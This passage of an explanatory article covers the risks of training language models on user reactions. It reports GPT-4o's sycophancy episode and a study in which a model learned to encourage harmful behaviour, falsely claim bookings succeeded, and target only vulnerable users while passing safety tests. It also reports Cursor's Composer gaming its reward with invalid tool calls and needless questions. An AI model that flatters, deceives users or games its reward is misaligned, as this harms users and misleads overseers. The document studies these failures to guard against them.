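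OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

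OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trial results look good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not report the weights of the signals or results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so the explanation is good evidence that user feedback contributed but weak evidence of how much. OpenAI also does not report how often training used each reaction. The episode is therefore a warning about what stored reactions measure, however many times a developer uses them.

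### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training could go. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the policy held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the policy trained on the best and worst with KTO, an algorithm that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. There were four settings:

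- Users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and rated it highly if it supported them. The policy learned to encourage the behaviour.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The policy learned to claim success, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The policy learned to leave out the risks.
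- Users asked political questions. The policy learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The policy learned to recognise the 2% from the background information it received about each user. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly towards everyone else. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy scored about the same as before training.

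The attempts to fix the problem are relevant to anyone planning to clean a log before reusing it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the policy switched from lying about success to subtly discouraging the booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training set, although it improved scores on safety tests.

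All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into them. In the advice setting, for example, users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn when some users reward harmful answers, but how many real users do so is still unknown.

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found less uniform results. The researchers adapted three of the settings, made half the users vulnerable, and used GRPO to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated vulnerable users than others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) and grow with it in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).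 The researchers attribute the reversal to details such as whether the prompt casts the model as a therapist and whether it states the user's vulnerability or leaves the model to infer it. In the therapy setting, safe answers could also earn high rewards, and larger models tended to find them.

The algorithm may also affect whether a model learns manipulation. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the earlier experiments collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so even a very rare manipulative answer could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. GRPO compared five answers to the same prompt, which mostly limited it to behaviour that the model already showed fairly often. They conclude that on-policy training preserves some of a model's earlier safety training, and that off-policy training bypasses this protection. This is another reason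 to be careful with logs from other models, which may contain successful manipulation that the current policy would rarely try. However, each run used only 600 training prompts, and longer training could weaken the protection.

### How Composer exploited its reward

The reward can also be wrong when the feedback is honest, because the software that collects users' reactions and converts them into rewards can fail. Jackson and colleagues describe two such failures in Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

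Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since these never brought a negative reward. The policy-gradient update may have caused this even though invalid calls earned no reward. When a valid attempt fails, the update makes it less probable, and some of the lost probability goes to invalid calls. If those calls are missing from the data, no update directly lowers their probability again. Cursor corrected the problem by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

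In the second failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice. In Tab, by contrast, showing nothing becomes the worse choice once a suggestion is likely enough to be accepted. Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Cursor did not publish the new formula.

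Both failures are reasons for a developer to store the raw record of each interaction. If Cursor had kept only the filtered examples and their rewards, replaying them would have repeated the mistake even after Cursor fixed the live system. With the raw records, a developer can apply the corrected rule to old data too.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to cheat but also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain when it isn't, so each exploit in effect produces a bug report.

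This argument is persuasive for failures that users can see and dislike, such as code that does not run. It is less persuasive for the clarifying questions, which Cursor found by tracking how often Composer made edits. It also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is not the case when users reward flattery. ChatGPT's users helped expose the GPT-4o problem within days, but only after the full release, and the earlier trial had made the model look better. In the simulated therapy setting, the vulnerable users were satisfied and would have had nothing to report.

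### Noise, poisoning and consent

Rare reactions are a noisy measure even with a very large number of users. At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts. A rise of 9.7% would add 97, while chance typically makes two groups of that size differ by about 46. A test with a million messages per group can easily detect the 28% rise that Han and colleagues measured, but can only just detect the 9.7% rise.

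Some users may also give misleading feedback on purpose. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They tried to filter out examples that taught the reward model to oppose safe behaviour, but this brought only marginal improvement, so they left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counter them. Their sampling also raised the share of hearts from 0.1% of real messages to 10% of training examples, so each heart, sincere or malicious, counted about 110 times as much relative to silence as it did in the original traffic.

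Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could train a model, by accident or on purpose, to behave harmfully only towards that user's own profile, but they did not test this. Neither their simulations nor Meta's live test measured how many malicious reactions it would take to change a production model.

Consent is difficult because a reaction is of little use without the conversation around it. Each of Han and colleagues' training examples included up to ten earlier turns of conversation. In 90% of the million examples, the user had not pressed the heart button, so pressing it cannot serve as consent to being in the dataset. These conversations may be very private. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". If a user later withdraws consent, the company can delete the conversation and stop reusing it, but any reward model or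 policy already trained on it will still reflect it until the company retrains that model.
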